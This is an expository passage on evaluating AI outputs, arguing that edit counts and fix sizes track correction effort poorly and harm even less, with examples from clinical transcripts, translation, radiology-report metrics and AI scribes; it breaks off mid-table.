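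The amount of rewriting also varies with the subject. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, found that a cut-off for the amount of rewriting that separated human from machine writing in one subject often failed in another. They trained a model to change human texts more and machine-written texts less, which made a single cut-off work better across 21 subjects. The training changed how much the model rewrote, even though the texts were as correct as before.

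A model can also leave real errors uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from elsewhere. Since the models could fix these errors, an evaluator may get better corrections by presenting every output as someone else's text. This won't help when the model can't identify the right answer. A model that wrongly treats 50 mg as the correct dose will leave it in the leaflet, whoever wrote it.

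### Checking the model's corrections

An evaluator can measure over-editing by mixing in texts known to be correct, as Fischer and Läubli did with professional translations. These should include texts written by people and texts written by models, because the correcting model may treat the two differently. If the correcting model makes four edits per 100 words in the correct texts and five in a system's output, the score is a very poor measure of the system's errors. Subtracting the four would not solve this, because the model may edit some styles more than others. To measure under-editing, the evaluator can put known errors, such as a wrong dose, into some of the correct texts and count how many the model fixes.

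Another check is to undo each edit and see whether the text is still acceptable. Suppose the output is "Take 50 mg two times a day" and the model changes it to "Take 5 mg twice daily", which takes five word edits. Restoring "two times a day" leaves a correct instruction, so the four edits to that phrase were unnecessary. Restoring "50" brings back the overdose, so that edit was needed. The check therefore reduces the measured fix from five edits to one. Edits that depend on each other have to be undone together, because restoring only "two" would produce nonsense.

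Someone still has to decide whether each version is acceptable, and a model's decision may depend on the prompt. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) asked three models to rate the importance of grammar edits, using prompts that gave them different roles. For each model, the average correlation between ratings from different prompts was at most 0.68. In extreme cases, a model largely reversed its ratings when the prompt cast it as a general reader instead of a linguist. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the decisions.

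The evaluator can test whether the ranking depends on the corrector by having several models from different developers correct every output. This matters most when one of the correctors also wrote some of the outputs. For each output, the evaluator can keep the smallest correction that passes the acceptability check, as with patches to programs. Without that check, keeping the smallest correction would favour correctors that miss errors.

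The evaluator should run each model several times and with differently worded prompts. Mao and colleagues found that repeated rewrites varied more for human texts than for machine-written ones, so a single run may be less reliable for human texts. Setting the model to choose its most likely words makes its corrections more repeatable, but they can still contain the same unnecessary edits every time.

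## Checking the size of the fix against the harm done

The size of the smallest fix may not match the harm an error does, however carefully an evaluator finds that fix, as with the misspelling and the overdose in the leaflet. Because the leaflet is invented, finding out how often this happens requires real errors and people who can judge their consequences.

### How to run the comparison

A fair test has four steps:

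1. Collect errors from ordinary use, at random if possible, along with some outputs that have no errors.
2. Measure the fix size of each output against a correction that someone has checked, and record both the number of edits and the length of the text.
3. Show experts the flawed version, the correct version and as much of the surrounding text as a real reader would have. At least two experts should separately judge what would happen if nobody corrected the error. They should not see the edit count, because someone who knows that an output scored 80% may look harder for danger.
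4. Compare the ratings with the fix sizes, both across severity levels and within them.

The evaluator checks whether errors at more dangerous levels need larger fixes on average, but an average can hide dangerous errors that need only small fixes. Suppose dangerous errors need four edits on average and harmless ones need two, but half of the dangerous errors need only one. A pharmacy that rechecks only the leaflets needing two or more edits would then miss half of the dangerous errors. The evaluator therefore also needs the spread of fix sizes within each level, and the spread of severity among errors with the same fix size. If one-word errors range from harmless to deadly, the evaluator can't use the edit count to sort them by severity.

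### Transcripts of what patients said

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) ran most of this test on speech recognition. They introduce the problem with a transcript that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". Correcting it takes replacing one word out of five, a word error rate (WER) of 20%. In the transcript of a whole consultation, the same error would hardly change the WER.

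Their material came from 42 conversations in English. Half were phone calls that an automated agent made to patients after cataract surgery for the health company Ufonia, where several of the researchers work. The other half were mock consultations with a family doctor. Google's Chirp system transcribed the phone calls and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the consultations. The researchers paired each patient's words with the transcript and discarded the perfect matches. They added badly transcribed replies from the mock consultations to cover a wide range of error rates. The final 298 pairs averaged 11 words and a WER of 51%.

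Two eye doctors read each pair with the preceding lines of the conversation and judged whether the uncorrected transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They labeled each pair 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, or 2 for a change with significant clinical impact.

Their instructions included two mock examples in which a doctor asks whether the patient's eye is painful and the patient answers, "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty." The labels below come from the instructions, and the edit counts come from comparing the words.

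| Transcript | Word edits | WER | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well it's painful | 5 | 63% | 2 |
| not painful, just bit gritty that's all | 5 | 63% | 0 |

Both transcripts are five edits away from the eight-word answer, but only the first would mislead a doctor.

The two clinicians gave the same label to 79% of the pairs. Most of the errors were harmless, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

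kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians' kappa was 0.54, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 54% of the pairs. Most disagreements were between "no change" and "minimal impact". The clinicians then met and agreed on a final label for each pair. Because the labels are uncertain, no metric could match them perfectly.

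The researchers removed fillers such as "um" before calculating the metrics. This made 20 pairs identical, so they compared 28 metrics on the other 278. The table gives the Kendall correlation between some of these metrics and the clinicians' labels. A higher number means that pairs with worse scores more consistently had greater clinical impact.

| Metric | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
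| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Characters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Word meanings, as a language model represents them | 0.23 |
| chrF | Runs of characters | 0.29 |
| Inference model (smallest of three) | Whether each version implies the other | 0.42 |

Transcripts with significant impact had a WER about 15 percentage points higher, on average, than harmless ones. But a correlation of 0.21 is far too weak for deciding which transcripts a doctor can trust. The inference models did best, probably because they test whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what matters. "It's painful" doesn't follow from "it's not painful", even though the two share most of their words.

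The choice of pairs affects these figures. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and can't mislead anyone, so including perfect transcripts would probably have raised WER's correlation. Leaving them out makes sense for studying which errors matter, but a clinic deciding which of its transcripts to recheck would need a sample that includes them.

Two of the real pairs show how a metric can rank transcripts in the wrong order. In the first, a doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answers "Not throat" and then describes a feeling in the lips. The transcript has "not so", so it no longer rules out a closing throat, which is a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The clinicians labelled it 2. In the second, a patient who has no nausea reports "feeling fine", but the transcript has "sitting fine", which the clinicians labelled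 0. The WER was 12% for the dangerous transcript and 33% for the harmless one, and all 28 metrics scored the dangerous transcript as better.

Both transcripts need two word edits. Their rates differ only because the edits are divided by the length of the reply, which is 17 words for the first and six for the second. One of the two edits in the dangerous transcript removes a stray "i". Ellis and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate the failure, so the pairs don't show how common it is.

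### A model that rates the harm

Ellis and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read both versions of a conversation and assign the label. They improved the prompt using software that tested prompts on some of 218 labelled pairs, had the model analyze its mistakes and propose better instructions, and used another 30 pairs to choose among the resulting prompts. The scoring gave the largest penalty for labelling a significant error as harmless.

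On the remaining 50 pairs, the model judge matched the final labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The two clinicians' original labels matched the final labels 94% and 80% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the clinicians because they settled the final labels themselves. With only 50 pairs, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 96%.

Other models did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same prompt. Averaged over five runs, kappa was 0.790 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.459 for GPT-5 and 0.138 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The software had tuned the prompt for Gemini, so these figures don't fairly rank the models, but they show that an evaluator who switches to a newer model should test the judge again.

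The prompt also contains judgements that may not suit other uses. It lists a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as an error with minor impact. That may be reasonable for a patient's passing remark in a follow-up call, but in a medicine leaflet the same change doubles the dose.

The study has other limits. Both clinicians were eye doctors, although 175 of the 298 pairs came from general practice. The two transcription systems worked on different conversations, so the study can't show which system is safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the correct transcripts of the phone calls, which people then checked, and it matched the patients' words to the transcripts. Any mistake it tends to make could therefore have affected both the labels and the judge. The labels record what two doctors thought they would have misunderstood, and nobody followed patients to see whether an error hurt them.

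A hospital could still use such a judge to compare transcription systems on test recordings. It could not use this one to warn a doctor about errors in a live transcript, because the judge, like WER, needs a correct transcript to compare against.

### Serious errors in translation

People who rely on a translation often can't read the original, so they have trouble noticing errors when the translation is fluent. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) looked for such errors in Arabic posts about mental health. They used Google Translate on 20,000 tweets that other researchers had already labelled for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. A classifier trained on English posts then looked for signs of mental illness in the translations. If it found none in the translation of a tweet labelled as indicating depression, the translation was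 checked manually. The manual check found about 2,200 mistranslations. The researchers considered about 800 of them critical, meaning that the English was fluent but dangerously misrepresented the message.

The table shows four of these errors, with the number of word edits each one needs.

| Correct translation | Machine translation | Edits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want to live by myself | I want to live for myself | 1 | 17% |
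| I really want to commit suicide | I really don't want to commit suicide | 1 | 17% |
| Distracted | Dispersed | 1 | 100% |
| I want to die now | My father is now dead | 5 | 100% |

All four hide a sign that somebody may need help. The first three have the same number of edits but different rates, and the last two have the same rate but different numbers of edits. Neither figure indicates how serious the error is.

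The researchers scored the translations with seven metrics and concluded that the averages "give a false confidence" in the translations. This fits BERTScore, which averaged 0.91 out of 1, but it fits TER less well. TER averaged 0.55, or 55 edits per 100 words, and few people would trust a translation with that score. Some of those edits may have been unnecessary, because annotators were asked for a correct translation but weren't asked to change as little as possible.

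The differences between types of error are stronger evidence. Most of the metrics gave better scores to omissions and to errors in negation, prepositions and spelling than to other errors, although every error in the collection was critical. But the collection has no harmless errors for comparison, so it can't show how well TER separates harmless errors from critical ones. The search found only errors that hid distress from the classifier, so the 800 examples also can't show how common critical errors are.

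Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, made the missing comparison possible by putting minor and critical errors into the same texts. They had GPT-4o add the errors to correct translations of COVID-19 information from English into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Five types of error were minor: misspellings, changed word order, synonyms, changed intensity (such as "very small" for "small") and added words with no new meaning. The three critical types added a new meaning, left something out or altered the meaning. A misspelling affected one or two words and an alteration affected a word or phrase, so the two could need fixes of similar size.

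Their method, AskQE, doesn't count edits. A language model writes questions that the English original answers. It then answers them twice, once from the original and once from the translation after Google Translate has turned it back into English. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers:

score = sum of the similarities between paired answers / number of questions

For the medicine instruction, one question might be how much to take. The answer is "5 mg" in the original and "50 mg" in the flawed translation. Translating the text back into English would probably remove a misspelling of "twice", so the answers would stay the same.

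The word overlap between answers averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings. The method separated the two types of error on average, which would be hard to do by counting edits, but it separated them less clearly for individual answers. About 32% of answers changed in some way when the only planted errors were misspellings, and about 38% stayed exactly the same when the errors altered the meaning, perhaps because some questions were about other parts of the sentence.

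An average over questions can hide a serious error, just as an average over words can. If nine answers match and the tenth has the wrong dose, the score is still about 0.9. Ki and colleagues suggest instead showing users only the questions whose answers differ, which in this example would be the one about the dose.

Severity in this experiment depended on the type of damage, and nobody rated the consequences of each error. Changing "small" to "very small" counts as minor even if the phrase describes the risk of a side effect. Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on real errors in biomedical translations, where simulated decisions to accept or reject a translation were more accurate with AskQE than with other metrics.

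### One wrong character and no small repair

In most of these examples, an editor has to change only the wrong words. But in a proof or calculation, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the fix can be much larger than the mistake.

Suppose someone claims that x² + 4x + 5 = 0 has a real solution. They rewrite the left side as (x + 2)² − 1, so (x + 2)² = 1, and x is −1 or −3. The minus sign before the 1 should be a plus. Correcting it gives (x + 2)² = −1, which no real number satisfies because squares of real numbers are never negative. Only one character was wrong, but no edits can turn the text into a valid proof of the claim, because the claim is false.

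The fix size depends on what the acceptable set contains. If it contains only proofs of the original claim, the set is empty and there is no fix. If it contains every correct answer about the same equation, the fix is to change the sign and rewrite the conclusion to say that there is no solution. If it contains all correct mathematics, one edit is enough, because changing the 5 in the equation to a 3 makes every line true. The proof is then about a different equation, but an evaluator who forgets to require an answer to the original question could still report a fix size of one.

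In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on unsolved mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Changing the sign would not have repaired the manuscripts, because the argument needed the wrong sign to work. A repair would have to prove the theorem another way, or narrow it to what the rest of the proof still supports. The two dependent papers would need a sound construction in place of the one they used. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, a spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it. The withdrawal suggests that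 the company had no repair after a day, but a longer search might find one.

OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Some of these edits may have been short, but even a small successful repair can greatly weaken a theorem. Adding one condition takes only a few words and can exclude the cases that mathematicians cared about most.

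The harm from an error in a proof also depends on how many other results rely on the proof, which an edit count doesn't measure. At least two other results relied on it in this case. Other work in the area may be unaffected. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reviews a manuscript on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, and notes that the manuscript, which is from the same release, doesn't cite the withdrawn paper on eightfolds.

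### When a larger fix should mean more harm

The total harm in a set of outputs can be written as

harm = number of errors × average harm per error

Fix size is at best a stand-in for the number of errors. It should track harm when both the average harm per error is about the same across the outputs being compared and each error takes about the same number of edits to fix.

The simplest case is a set of errors of the same kind with similar stakes. If two leaflets contain only misspellings, the one that needs more edits is probably worse. HTER's moderate to strong correlations with quality ratings fit this explanation if most errors in those translations had similar consequences, but the raters judged meaning, not harm. Errors with similar stakes can still need fixes of different sizes if they differ in kind. The errors that Saadany and colleagues collected were all critical, yet some needed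 one edit and others needed a new sentence.

Comparing whole systems should also help, because unusual errors partly cancel out over thousands of outputs. Östling and colleagues' grammar scores support this for language quality, since they were more reliable for whole tools than for single sentences. None of the studies described here has shown the same for harm, and the comparison could fail if the system with fewer errors makes a larger share of dangerous ones. Suppose one translation system makes 100 errors in a batch of leaflets and 2% of them are dangerous, while another makes 60 errors and 5% are dangerous. The second system needs 40% fewer corrections but produces three dangerous errors instead of two.

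An evaluator can check for this by having experts rate a random sample of errors from each system. The sample has to be large because dangerous errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate of dangerous errors from a 5% rate, the evaluator needs about 600 errors from each system.

Fix size is most useful when the main concern is the labour of correction. If a competent editor will check every output before anyone relies on it, a wrong dose only takes time to find and correct. The timing studies by Devatine and Abraham and by Vadehra and colleagues support this use, though edits explained only part of the time taken. But the editor has to notice the error. The translators who corrected French research abstracts missed many errors, and a clinician may also sign off a draft with errors still in it. An error the editor misses can do its full harm, however little work it would have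 taken to correct.

### When a small fix can mean serious harm

Negations and numbers are the clearest exceptions, because a tiny edit can completely change what a sentence means. The evidence for negation comes from the medical transcripts and the Arabic tweets. The evidence for numbers comes mainly from cases such as the digoxin death, since none of the three studies reports results for numbers separately.

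Changing who or what a sentence is about can be just as serious. In one of the tweets, a woman wrote that she hadn't eaten for two days, and Google's translation said "he" instead of "I", which hid a possible symptom of depression. A wrong drug name or "left" for "right" could do similar damage. But not every such error is dangerous. The two clinicians were told to give a label of 0 to mistakes in administrative details, such as an address, even if the mistakes changed the meaning.

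The fix for an omission grows with the length of the missing text, so a system that drops a whole page will get a bad score. But for short omissions, the score depends on how many words are missing, not on what they meant. Restoring a missing "not" takes one edit, while restoring a patient's remarks about the weather might take twenty. Omissions are also hard to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

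An evaluator can check separately for serious errors that have small fixes by comparing the negations, numbers and names in each output with those in its correction. A person should review any mismatch, whatever the size of the fix. The evaluator can also give serious corrections more weight in the score, but someone then has to choose the weights.

Fix size is also a poor guide when software acts on the output, because the harm depends on whether the error changes the action. The classifier in the Arabic study labels a tweet as showing signs of mental illness or not. A translation can differ from the original in many words without changing that label, while a single "don't" may change it. The evaluator can test this by running the software on both the flawed and corrected outputs. If the software flags a suicidal tweet in the corrected translation but not in the flawed one, the error is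 serious even if the fix is a single word.

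## Weighting each correction by its seriousness

An evaluator who wants a score to reflect harm can keep the smallest fix and change what each correction in it costs. The evaluator finds the fix by counting edits, gives every correction a weight for the harm its error would have done, and adds up the weights:

weighted score = sum of the weights of the corrections in the smallest fix

If every weight is 1, the score equals the size of the fix. If the wrong dose in the leaflet has a weight of 25 and the misspelling has a weight of 1, the two errors no longer get the same score. The smallest fix has to be found without using the weights. Otherwise, the fix with the lowest total weight could be a long rewrite that avoids every heavily weighted edit, and a dangerous error would look minor.

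### Correcting X-ray reports line by line

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI-written chest X-ray reports. A language model receives the AI's report and a correct one, then lists the fewest lines to delete, rewrite or insert so that the content matches. It explains each correction and rates the error as not actionable (1 point), actionable but not urgent (2), urgent (3) or an emergency (4). A fifth label, also worth 1 point, marks made-up comparisons with an earlier X-ray.

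To test the method, Huang and colleagues took X-rays from 100 examinations of 14 patients and had AI models write the reports. Two radiologists, one still in training, divided the work. They looked at the images, corrected the reports line by line with as few changes as possible, and rated each error. Their corrected reports are therefore targeted references. The table shows how often two language models made the same type of correction as the radiologist.

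| Radiologist's decision | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line alone | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| Delete the line | 80.6% | 97.4% |
| Rewrite the line | 86.8% | 94.0% |
| Insert at least one line in the report | 68.8% | 93.8% |

GPT-4 did badly on insertions partly because it often rewrote a line when the radiologist had deleted it and inserted a new one. The resulting text can be the same, but a rewrite counts as one correction, while a deletion and an insertion count as two. If the error was an emergency and both of the radiologist's corrections carry that rating, the total is 8 points instead of 4. The weight should therefore be applied once per error, however many edits it takes to correct.

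These figures come from an easy case, because each correct report differed from the AI's only where a radiologist had changed something. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased some of the AI's reports, GPT-4 left only 72% of the correct lines unchanged and Opus left 51%. Even when two reports meant the same thing, Opus made an average of 3.5 corrections. It rated most of them as not actionable, but that rating still carries a one-point penalty, so the total penalty for a harmless paraphrase could be almost as large as the penalty for an emergency.

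The model's severity ratings were roughly right. Huang and colleagues compared the model's worst rating for each report with the radiologist's, on a scale where a report without errors gets 0. The two differed by an average of 0.84 of a level, and by 0.62 on an older set of 60 examinations. The model had an advantage, though, because it was given the corrections made by the radiologist whose ratings it had to match.

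To score a whole report, Huang and colleagues used either the worst rating or the sum of the ratings. The worst rating ignores the number of errors, while the sum gives four trivial errors the same score as one emergency. They used the sum to compare FineRadScore with other metrics. With Opus, the sum had a Kendall correlation of 0.74 with the number of errors radiologists had found in 200 reports. A plain error count from GREEN, another metric based on a language model, reached 0.79. But the radiologists' total counted every error equally, so this test can't show whether the severity weights were right.

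### What newer radiology metrics changed

Some of the same researchers later dropped the line corrections. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list the abnormal findings in each report and match them. A missed or invented finding weighs 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is normal for the patient. The model is also given the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray. Calcium in the aorta weighs 0 in a 75-year-old but may weigh 0.5 in a 25-year-old, although adding it to the report takes the same edit for both patients.

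A finding with a wrong detail earns partial credit:

credit = w × w / (w + penalties for wrong details)

A serious mistake in a detail has a penalty of 0.5. If a report describes an urgent finding in the wrong lung, the credit is 1 × 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Baharoon and colleagues reason that such a report still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. This credit makes sense if a radiologist checks the report against the image, but it would be far too generous if a surgeon acted on the report directly.

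Baharoon and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted error counts with the number of clinically significant errors that radiologists had counted in four sets of 50 reports. The unweighted counts had correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the radiologists' counts, and the weighted counts had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The gain is small, and some gain was likely because the radiologists' counts left out insignificant errors. CRIMSON's final score, which also gives credit for correct findings and adjusts for how much there was to find, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.71, lower than those of the unweighted counts.

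In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether metrics could tell dangerous errors from harmless differences. They used 200 pairs of reports with a clinically significant error and 200 with only harmless variation, and for each metric they chose the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake. FineRadScore classified 86.5% of the dangerous pairs and 68.5% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 75.0% and 80.5% for CRIMSON. The two metrics ran on different language models, so the weights may not explain the difference. BLEU classified only 19% of each group correctly, much worse than guessing. In this collection, the harmless rewordings usually shared fewer words with the correct report than the dangerous errors did.

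*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the severity levels but drops the sliding weights. It counts all the errors in a report and, separately, the significant ones. It also checks normal findings, which CRIMSON leaves out. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error because the report doesn't answer the doctor's question. If the scan was ordered for another reason, the same omission may not count as an error.

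### The translation scale and what it does to rankings

In translation, the weights come from the MQM framework. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the framework's default scale, which *MQM-APE* used for minor, major and critical errors.

| Severity | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
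| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how well the text serves its purpose |
| Major | 5 | Seriously affects understanding, reliability or use |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm |

On one scorecard in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, the translation lost 16 points for four mistranslated noun phrases, because three of them were major errors, but lost one point for an omission.

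Suppose one X-ray report leaves out six findings that need no action, such as an extra rib. Another leaves out only a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest can stop the heart from pumping properly. If adding each missing finding counts as one correction, the first report needs six and the second needs one, so an unweighted count rates the first as six times as bad. With MQM's weights, the first scores 6 and the second scores 25, so the second is rated worse.

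Some severity scales still rate six trivial omissions as worse than one that could kill the patient. The order reverses only if the worst kind of error weighs more than six times as much as the mildest. FineRadScore's summed ratings would give 6 points to the report with six trivial omissions and 4 to the report with the potentially fatal one, and CRIMSON's weights would give them 1.5 and 1.

Two scales that translators use can also conflict. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets weights of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. The table shows these weights divided by 50 for comparison.

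| Translations compared | MQM | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minor errors or 1 major error | 4 or 5 | 4 or 3 |
| 28 minor errors or 1 critical error | 28 or 25 | 28 or 30 |

In both rows, the translation that looks worse on one scale looks better on the other.

Dividing by length causes the same problem here as it does for an edit rate. The Parliament's formula subtracts 100 × penalty / characters from a perfect mark of 100. If every error type has a weight of 1, one critical error in a 1,500-character sample reduces the mark to zero. In a 15,000-character sample, the same error lowers it by only 10 points. Lommel and colleagues note that many systems avoid this by failing any translation that contains a critical error.

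The weights also reflect measured harm less than their names suggest. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced separating the systems with keeping their ranking stable when the sample of texts changed. They left out the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about it.

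In their results, the choice of weights affects the order of some systems but not others. In English to German, eTranslation averaged 1.18 points per segment for major errors and 1.16 for minor ones, while Tencent's system averaged 1.15 and 1.22. With a major weight of 5, eTranslation was slightly better. Doubling that weight brings both to 3.52, and a still higher weight puts Tencent ahead. The three human translations and the best machine system keep their places whatever the weights are, because each had lower scores for both major and minor errors than everything ranked below it. An evaluator can check for this before arguing about weights, since no sensible choice of weights will change the order of two systems if one does better at every level of severity.

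### Weights from the change in meaning

Software can weight each correction by undoing it alone and measuring how much the meaning changes. Suppose the output "Take 50 mg twise daily" is corrected to "Take 5 mg twice daily". Undoing only the dose correction gives "Take 50 mg twice daily", and undoing only the spelling correction gives "Take 5 mg twise daily". The dose correction gets the larger weight because undoing it changes the meaning more.

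*IMPARA* (Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2022) used such weights to evaluate grammar correction. According to *IMPARA-GED* (2025), the method applies two different selections of corrections to the same faulty sentence and adds up the weights in each. A model then learns to score the version with the higher total above the other. After training, it can score a corrected sentence without a reference. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* instead uses weights to show a writer which suggested edits matter most.

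Other grammar metrics keep a reference and change the weights. According to *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026), the standard metric ERRANT gives every edit a weight of 1, while PT-ERRANT calculates the weight with BERTScore. *CLEME2.0* (2024) calculates weights in a similar way, with a negative weight for a correction that makes the sentence worse. It also tries using a small language model to rate each edit from 1 to 5.

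IMPARA compares sentences using a language model's numerical representations of their meaning, and BERTScore uses similar ones. These representations may barely change when a number is altered or a "not" is dropped. In the clinical speech study, inference models matched doctors' severity labels better than BERTScore did.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) presents SEScore, a metric trained on correct sentences to which software has added up to five errors. After each error, an inference model estimates the probability that the old sentence implies the new one, and the probability of the reverse. If both are at least 0.9, the penalty for the error is 1 point, and otherwise it is 5. Testing only whether the old sentence implies the new one would miss omissions. "Take 5 mg twice daily with food" implies "Take 5 mg twice daily", but the second doesn't imply the first,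 so the penalty for leaving out "with food" is 5.

On translations, SEScore had an average correlation of 0.195 with human ratings, compared with 0.154 for earlier metrics trained without such ratings. But it measures changes in meaning rather than harm, so it would deduct 5 points for an error that sends a patient to the wrong floor, the same as for one that causes a tenfold overdose.

### Reporting two numbers

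With steep weights, the size of the smallest fix has little influence on the score. Suppose a report has six minor errors and one critical error, for a total of 31 points, 25 of them from the critical error. If a second rater calls that error major, the total drops to 11. If the editor instead makes two unnecessary minor corrections, the total rises only from 31 to 33. The score mainly reflects the severity of one error, although it appears to measure the whole report.

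The list of corrections is still useful because it lets people check the score. Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with asking the same language model how many significant errors a report contained. The model's direct answers agreed with radiologists' assessments about as well as RadMatch's results did, and agreed better on the total number of errors in CT reports. But radiologists could check RadMatch's list item by item. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, and agreed with the rating for 75 of the 100 errors it called significant.

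Radiologists also disagree with each other more about severity than about the number of errors. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists independently mark the errors in the same 300 CT reports. Their counts had a correlation of 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. Part of the gap may arise because they marked fewer than one significant error per reading on average, so a single disagreement had more effect. The radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they marked to be significant, although the researchers had meant every error they planted to be significant. A weighted total combines the number of errors with the less reliable judgement of their severity, and a reader can't separate the two afterwards.

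The two numbers also measure different things. Huang and colleagues linked the severity of errors to patients' health and the number of wrong lines to the time a radiologist needs to correct them. They did not measure either link, but the distinction is sensible. A total of 25 points could come from 25 slips that take an editor time to fix or from one mistake that endangers a patient. A hospital might allow more time for editing in the first case and decide not to use the system in the second.

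*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one number can't easily match both experts' error counts and their ratings of overall quality. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN's plain error count had a correlation of 0.56 with experts' error counts on one collection of reports, compared with 0.33 for GREEN's overall score. On another collection, where experts had rated each report's overall quality from 0 to 5, the count had a correlation of 0.20 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for the score. The collections covered different kinds of scans, which may explain some of the reversal. CRIMSON and FineRadScore, which weight severity more elaborately, did not solve the problem. CRIMSON had a lower correlation than GREEN's overall score on both collections with all three judges tested, and FineRadScore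 did in five of the six comparisons.

An evaluator can therefore report both the fix size and the number of serious errors. The two X-ray reports would get "six corrections, none serious" and "one correction, one serious". Counting serious errors still involves weights, because a serious error counts as 1 and any other error counts as 0. The evaluator should publish the threshold for a serious error and how often raters agreed on whether an error met it.

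Someone who has to choose one system can set a limit on serious errors, then pick the system with the smallest average fix among those that meet it. This avoids deciding how many misspellings equal an overdose. But the limit can be arbitrary too. If the limit is two serious errors per 1,000 reports, a system with three is rejected even if it needs half as much editing.

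## Using the corrections people make in everyday work

Hiring people to correct a sample of outputs costs money, so the sample is usually small. Many organisations already have far more corrections, because their staff edit machine drafts every day before sending or signing them. Software can store each draft with its final version and count the edits between them. This costs very little, and the people making the edits know the subject.

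But unlike coached translation editors, they are not trying to make the smallest fix. They reword correct text to suit their taste, and they add information that the system never had. They also leave some errors alone, either because the repair isn't worth the effort or because they don't notice. Roughly, then,

observed edits = smallest fix − repairs not made + changes not needed

Suppose a system drafts "Take 50 mg two times a day" and a busy pharmacist changes this to "Take 50 mg twice daily". The log shows four word edits. But the dose is wrong, and the smallest fix is a single edit to it, which the pharmacist didn't make, so the formula gives 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. Someone who saw only the log would think the draft had needed a fair amount of work and was now correct.

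### How much doctors change

Some of the most detailed figures come from hospitals, where doctors use AI scribes. These programs listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis created 7,545 notes with a scribe. The vendor's data give

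share of words changed = words added, deleted or replaced / words in the final note

Because of a technical problem, the vendor could supply this figure for only 960 individual notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The vendor also supplied each physician's average, which ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Everyone used the same product, so the physicians' habits and specialties probably explain much of this range.

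The physicians also rated 356 drafts for omissions, inventions, bias and details that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. They scored the severity of each of these four types of error from 0 to 5, and about 68% of the drafts received a 0 for all four. If physicians had edited only to correct such errors, they would have left about two-thirds of the notes untouched instead of 14.9%. The ratings and the edit data came from different samples of notes, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

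The results by specialty point the same way.

| Specialty | Notes with edit data | Median share of words changed | Notes rated | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 571 | 8.3% | 182 | 1.8 |
| Internal medicine | 364 | 9.5% | 115 | 1.4 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 21 | 34.4% | 26 | 4.0 |

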